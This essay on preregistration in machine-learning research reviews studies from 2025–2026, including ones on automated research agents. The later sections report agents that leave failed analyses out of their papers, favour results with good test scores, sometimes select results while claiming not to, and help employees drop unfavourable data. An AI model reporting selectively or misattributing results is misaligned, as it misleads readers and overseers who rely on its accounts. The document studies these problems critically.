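Xu and Chen report, to the second, when they froze the plans for their first three studies. They registered their fourth study on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. But they did not save some of the required fingerprints before the first replication run, so they call all of that study's results descriptive. They deserve credit for this, because they could have kept quiet about the lapse and claimed a confirmed result.

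Other studies from late 2026 vary a good deal in what outsiders can check:

- For *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), the researchers uploaded their frozen plan and code to a public repository before the first model run. The hosting company's activity log supplies an independent date for each step.
- For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the frozen version is in a repository that reviewers can see on request, and the paper prints its hash. The researchers changed the two confirmatory scripts five times after the freeze, but say that no change affected an estimate.
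- For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), the researchers kept the plan in a local repository and describe its dates as self-attested. They published a log of 20 deviations. They wrote 13 of these before the first live check and six after it but before seeing any group results.
- For *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), the registration openly lists three training runs from before the freeze and ten from after it. A sceptical reader can ask for the result from the ten alone.

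A printed hash proves that the released plan is the one the researchers hashed. But if the hash first appears in the finished paper, it doesn't show that the plan is older than the paper.

| Device | What an outsider can verify | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in a public registry or repository | The plan existed by that date | Nobody had already run the study |
| Plan in a private repository, with a hash in the paper | The released plan matches the hash | The plan came before the results |
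| Test data sealed in code | The released program refuses to open them early | Nobody used a copy or a different program |
| Hashes of the trained models | The models are the ones fingerprinted | The fingerprints came before the test |
| Ledger of predictions | Every prediction in the released plan has a verdict | The predictions were risky and came first |
| Log of deviations | What the researchers say they changed, and why | The log is complete |

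These devices still help honest researchers, who are much more likely to open a test set by accident or forget a failed prediction than to forge a date. Because of his seal, for example, Modgil declined to rerun one network on data he had already used.

Registration also makes failures harder to hide. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model's internal state contains information about a path it did not choose. The registered method got 2.0% of cases right on a test set that Sion opened once, compared with 19.5% for a simple baseline. Sion reports the failure in the abstract and labels the follow-up experiments exploratory.

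### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a design that prevents a researcher from running the confirmatory test before registering it. The design is for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to judge whether people ate less after an intervention. In such studies, a researcher can reword the prompt or change the settings until the model gives the answer she wants. Under the protocol, she finalises the procedure on current models, registers it, and runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. She must also define "eligible" precisely enough that an outsider could decide whether any new model qualifies.

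Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks in which the true effect was zero. One task was to detect AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, when hardly any reviewer could have used a language model. The other was to compare food diaries from two consecutive days with no intervention between them. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it also produced one on the next model released. It did not in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second.

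They registered the experiment in March 2026 and then followed their protocol. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them failed on the first new model. This agrees with the earlier results, but with only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate of six out of seven is about 42% to nearly 100%.

The figure for the food diaries also needs care, because much of the protection on this task could come from lucky results failing to repeat, rather than from tricks that work on one model and fail on another. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so its "hack" would fail to repeat about 69% of the time, close to the observed 72.7%. The protocol is useful against both problems, but the experiment doesn't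 separate them well.

The same approach can work for other studies of methods if new problems or datasets arrive regularly. A team could register a comparison of mathematical models on next year's competition problems, or of classifiers on the next 40 datasets added to a repository. The team would have to wait for the problems or datasets to arrive, and it could still register several conflicting plans and publish only the one that worked.

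### When another attempt costs a few cents

Registration is hardest to make work in experiments on AI agents, where another attempt may take seconds and cost pennies. Horton and colleagues, quoted in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, found it hard to see what registration could add when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper argues that human experiments are protected partly by their expense, which discourages researchers from trying every variant, and that registration has to replace this protection in experiments on AI agents.

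The paper illustrates the danger with anchoring, people's tendency to let an irrelevant number pull their estimates towards it. The experiment crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for 2,430 versions in total. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the index used. Scores across the versions ranged from below zero, meaning that the anchor pushed estimates away, to above one. A researcher could pick three models and report that all three show humanlike anchoring, and the selection would look like a robustness check.

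This spread shows how much room researchers have to choose. It doesn't measure how wrong a typical study is, because some of the spread must reflect real differences between models and questions.

Researchers using the proposed template are asked for the history of their pilot runs because readers can't otherwise tell whether a plan was filed before or after a long search. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts has done nothing wrong, but readers should know that the registered prompt may be the one that gave the expected answer. She can also register rules for adapting the study, such as lengthening the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%. Or she can register a set of models and prompts and a rule for combining the results, then report all the results.

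Nobody can verify the pilot history, but under this template a researcher who hides her pilots has to make a false statement, which shared logs could later contradict. Under an ordinary registration, she could just leave them out. The requirement probably works more by discouraging concealment than by making it impossible.

### An automated researcher that leaves out its failures

AI systems now run entire studies, and their designers can build reporting rules into the software. The system in *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) takes a dataset, forms a hypothesis, runs experiments and writes a paper. It completed papers on all 36 datasets they tried, from earthquakes to bird calls.

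Several of its rules are stricter than those most human researchers follow. Every reported number must come from the output of a program that actually ran. The main finding must survive a correction for multiple tests and can't merely be the best of many noisy attempts. That correction must count analyses that the paper leaves out. If no finding qualifies, the system must return a mixed or null verdict.

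But the instructions also require the system to put any failed or weak analysis, "including a failed PRIMARY", on a separate list, with the rule that "the paper does not mention it". The omitted analyses stay in the run's log. Across the 36 runs, the system included 265 analyses in its papers and left out 67, about a fifth of the total. The software enforces this rule, and in 26 runs it rejected a draft for still including a non-significant analysis.

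Suppose the system sets out to test whether birds call more before rain, and runs nine analyses. The planned test fails, but another analysis shows that calls are longer at dawn, with p = 0.002. This result survives the correction for nine tests, since 0.05/9 is about 0.0056, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The paper can present the dawn finding as its main result without mentioning rain. Readers don't learn that the original hypothesis failed, and another team may test it again. Anyone who combines the published studies of birds and rain will find only the ones that found a link.

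The correction therefore addresses the risk of a false alarm but not selective reporting. Li and colleagues describe these rules as a guard against HARKing. The rules prevent the system from promoting a weak result, but they allow it to replace a failed main hypothesis with a stronger finding, which is close to HARKing.

The scoring of the papers couldn't reveal the omitted analyses either. Two language models checked whether each headline number in a paper matched the record of results, but they were not asked to check whether every recorded result appeared in the paper. Factual accuracy received the highest average score of the seven criteria, 7.7 out of 10. The omissions would be easy to fix because the software already has a list of the omitted analyses and could print it as an appendix.

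### Do AI agents report selectively when nobody tells them to?

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two earlier systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that no model could have seen, which was to predict whether a sequence of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule. Neither system trained on the test data, and neither showed signs of picking the performance measure that looked best. However, both chose which experiments to report partly by their test results, and preferred those with good test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. This has the same effect as trying many variants on a test set and publishing the best result.

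Results from 2026 are mixed on whether coding agents select results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that agents sometimes select strongly while claiming not to, and sometimes don't select at all. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose the result closest to a given hypothesis from among defensible analyses. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. With 20 runs per group, these results rule out a dramatic effect but not a moderate one.

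In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents began with marketable claims but abandoned them in favour of negative results. Seven of the 11 people surveyed had expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick.

People can also prompt an agent to bias an analysis. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps employees analyse product experiments. Some employees asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a reason to exclude an inconvenient date. In several sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing unfavourable days. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests.

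Agents also misreport their work in ways other than selection. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes invented numbers from real numbers that a paper attributes to the wrong experiment, measure or run, and notes that no study has measured how often each occurs. A registered plan would do little against either error, but checking the paper against a log of the run could expose both.

Software can record every command an AI agent runs, so research done by agents can have a complete log, unlike research done by people. To test how much these logs help, Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether a study had one of the flaws they were looking for. The model was 51% accurate, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% accurate when it also saw the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research.

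A log covers only one run, though. If each run has a 5% chance of a false positive, someone who starts the agent ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one, and can submit that run with a complete and truthful log. Registering the number of runs in advance would prevent this, as long as the researcher keeps to it. *Inference after coding agents* proposes a statistical alternative that estimates how an agent selects its results and corrects for that selection. The method assumes that the agent accurately reports the analyses it carried out.

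AI models might also review plans before anyone runs the study, which would make registered reports much less work, but they are not reliable enough to do this alone. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published papers and added one methodological flaw to a copy of each. Models saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sound design both times. Opus 5, one of the two best models, did so for 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. This figure may understate the model's ability, because the researchers had removed pairs that were easy for models and estimate that 14% of the remaining pairs are invalid.

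Models tended to prefer a flawed design if it was more specific, more openly described or closer to common practice. A registered plan is usually specific and open, so an AI reviewer might approve a bad one because of those qualities.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Planning takes time, and a researcher may have to report an analysis she no longer thinks is best. Deviations are also normal, as the logs from 2026 show, and they give readers more to read. But plans now take less work to write. An AI coding agent drafted Modgil's registrations for his approval, and his three studies took about two weeks and 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card.

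Most evidence that registration helps comes from psychology. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* cites three studies for the claim that registered research reports smaller effects and more null results, but they don't support it equally. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of registered reports in psychology confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. But van den Akker and colleagues (2024), who compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, found neither smaller effects nor fewer positive results. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and more of them calculated the required sample size in advance.

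A plausible explanation for the difference is that journals accept registered reports before the results exist, which removes the reward for a positive finding that ordinary registration leaves in place. However, none of these comparisons was randomised, and researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison in machine learning. The registered studies from 2026 report many failures, including 12 of the 34 predictions that Li and Sreedhar could score. That is encouraging, but researchers who volunteer to register their studies are probably more willing than most to publish a failure. If the psychology results carry over, conferences would gain more by accepting studies with good plans before the results are known than by asking every author for a time-stamped plan.

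Registration doesn't forbid any analysis, though critics also fear that it will discourage exploration. Modgil's work shows how the two can fit together. The only result in his first study that looked like learned physics was one he had not planned to find. He followed it up on new data, found that his first explanation was wrong, and registered a different hypothesis for the second study. Exploration took about 42 of his 70 hours of computing.

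The fear is more reasonable when it is about rewards. If reviewers come to treat "confirmatory" as a mark of quality, researchers will have an incentive to register predictions that are almost certain to pass, and to spend less time on questions they can't yet predict anything about. A ledger with 40 safe predictions would look better than Li and Sreedhar's, but readers would learn less from it. Reviewers can counter this by asking how likely each prediction was to fail. Modgil's registration for his third study already includes such an estimate, in which the coding agent put the chance of a full pass at 60%.
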